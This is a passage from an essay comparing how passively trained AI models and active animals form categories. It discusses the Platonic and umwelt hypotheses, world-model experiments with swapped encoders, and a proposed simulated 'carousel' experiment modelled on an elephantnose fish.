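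The agreement is coarser than it sounds. If two models each picked their *k* neighbours at random from the same group of 21 instructions, they would share a fraction *k*/21 of them on average. The scores for the agent and the language model Llama follow this pattern closely:

| Neighbours compared | Agent and Llama | Random picks from a shared group of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
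| 10 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| 15 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The 108 instructions combine six opening phrases, six colours and three objects, so each instruction shares its colour with 17 others and its opening phrase with 17. The match between the two models may show little more than that both group instructions that share a word. The agent also learned by copying a bot's recorded actions, so its training was as passive as Llama's.

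Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, compared world models, which predict what an agent will see next if it takes a given action. The models received the same camera images but used different image encoders, which the researchers kept fixed. As the models learned to predict, those with transformer encoders mostly came to represent situations in more similar ways, while the one with a ResNet, an older type of encoder, stayed different.

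The Platonic hypothesis applies only to capable models, and the ResNet model was usually the worst at planning. But in a maze task it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three models with large transformer encoders. Its representation was still the least like the other models'. That fits the umwelt hypothesis, which counts architecture among the constraints that keep models' representations different.

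Li and colleagues also joined the first half of one model to the second half of another using a small trained adapter. In the maze, these hybrids succeeded 72% to 90% of the time. In a harder task with a wall, they succeeded 0% to 64% of the time, compared with 56% to 90% for the original models. Predicting the results of actions can therefore make parts of models interchangeable, but not reliably.

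All these models learned from recorded actions, so neither study compares a learner that chose its own actions with one that didn't. Held and Hein's carousel would be easy to rebuild in software, without the flaws of the original. Researchers could train three copies of one network in the same simulated river, each with an elephantnose fish's electric sense. The first copy would control its own movements. The second would receive the first copy's inputs and a record of its movements, and the third would receive only the inputs. All three would have the same objective, such as predicting the next input.

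### What passive training predicts

Passive models may form fewer categories tied to use, such as "climbable" or "edible". This seems likely when their data contain no trace of anyone using anything. But data often contain such traces, and a passive model can learn categories from another system's actions, much as Lampinen and colleagues' agent learned from an expert. Evo 2 has never made a protein, yet it learned which DNA letters end a gene, a distinction that matters because cells act on it.

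The other possibility, that the training objective takes the place of use, has better support. Tessera and AlphaEarth learned from largely the same satellite data but distinguish different things, probably because their objectives differ. An elephantnose fish treats a buried capacitor much like a larva because both seem worth eating. A passive model of the same signals would group the two objects only if that helped it fill in missing parts of a recording. It might instead group objects by how predictable their signals are, which wouldn't help a fish find food.

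Passive training could make unfamiliar categories more likely, because the model doesn't have to divide the world in ways that suit a body. But it also makes it harder to show that these categories are concepts. An animal can apply an old category to a new problem by itself, while a passive model needs someone to set the problem and often to train a new output layer, as researchers did with PolarBERT's latent for bright, clean events.

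The river experiment could test how much of this comes from action itself. If the second copy formed the same categories as the first and the third didn't, a record of movement would be enough, and a model could be given that record without moving. If only the first copy grouped objects by what a fish could do with them, choosing actions would matter too.
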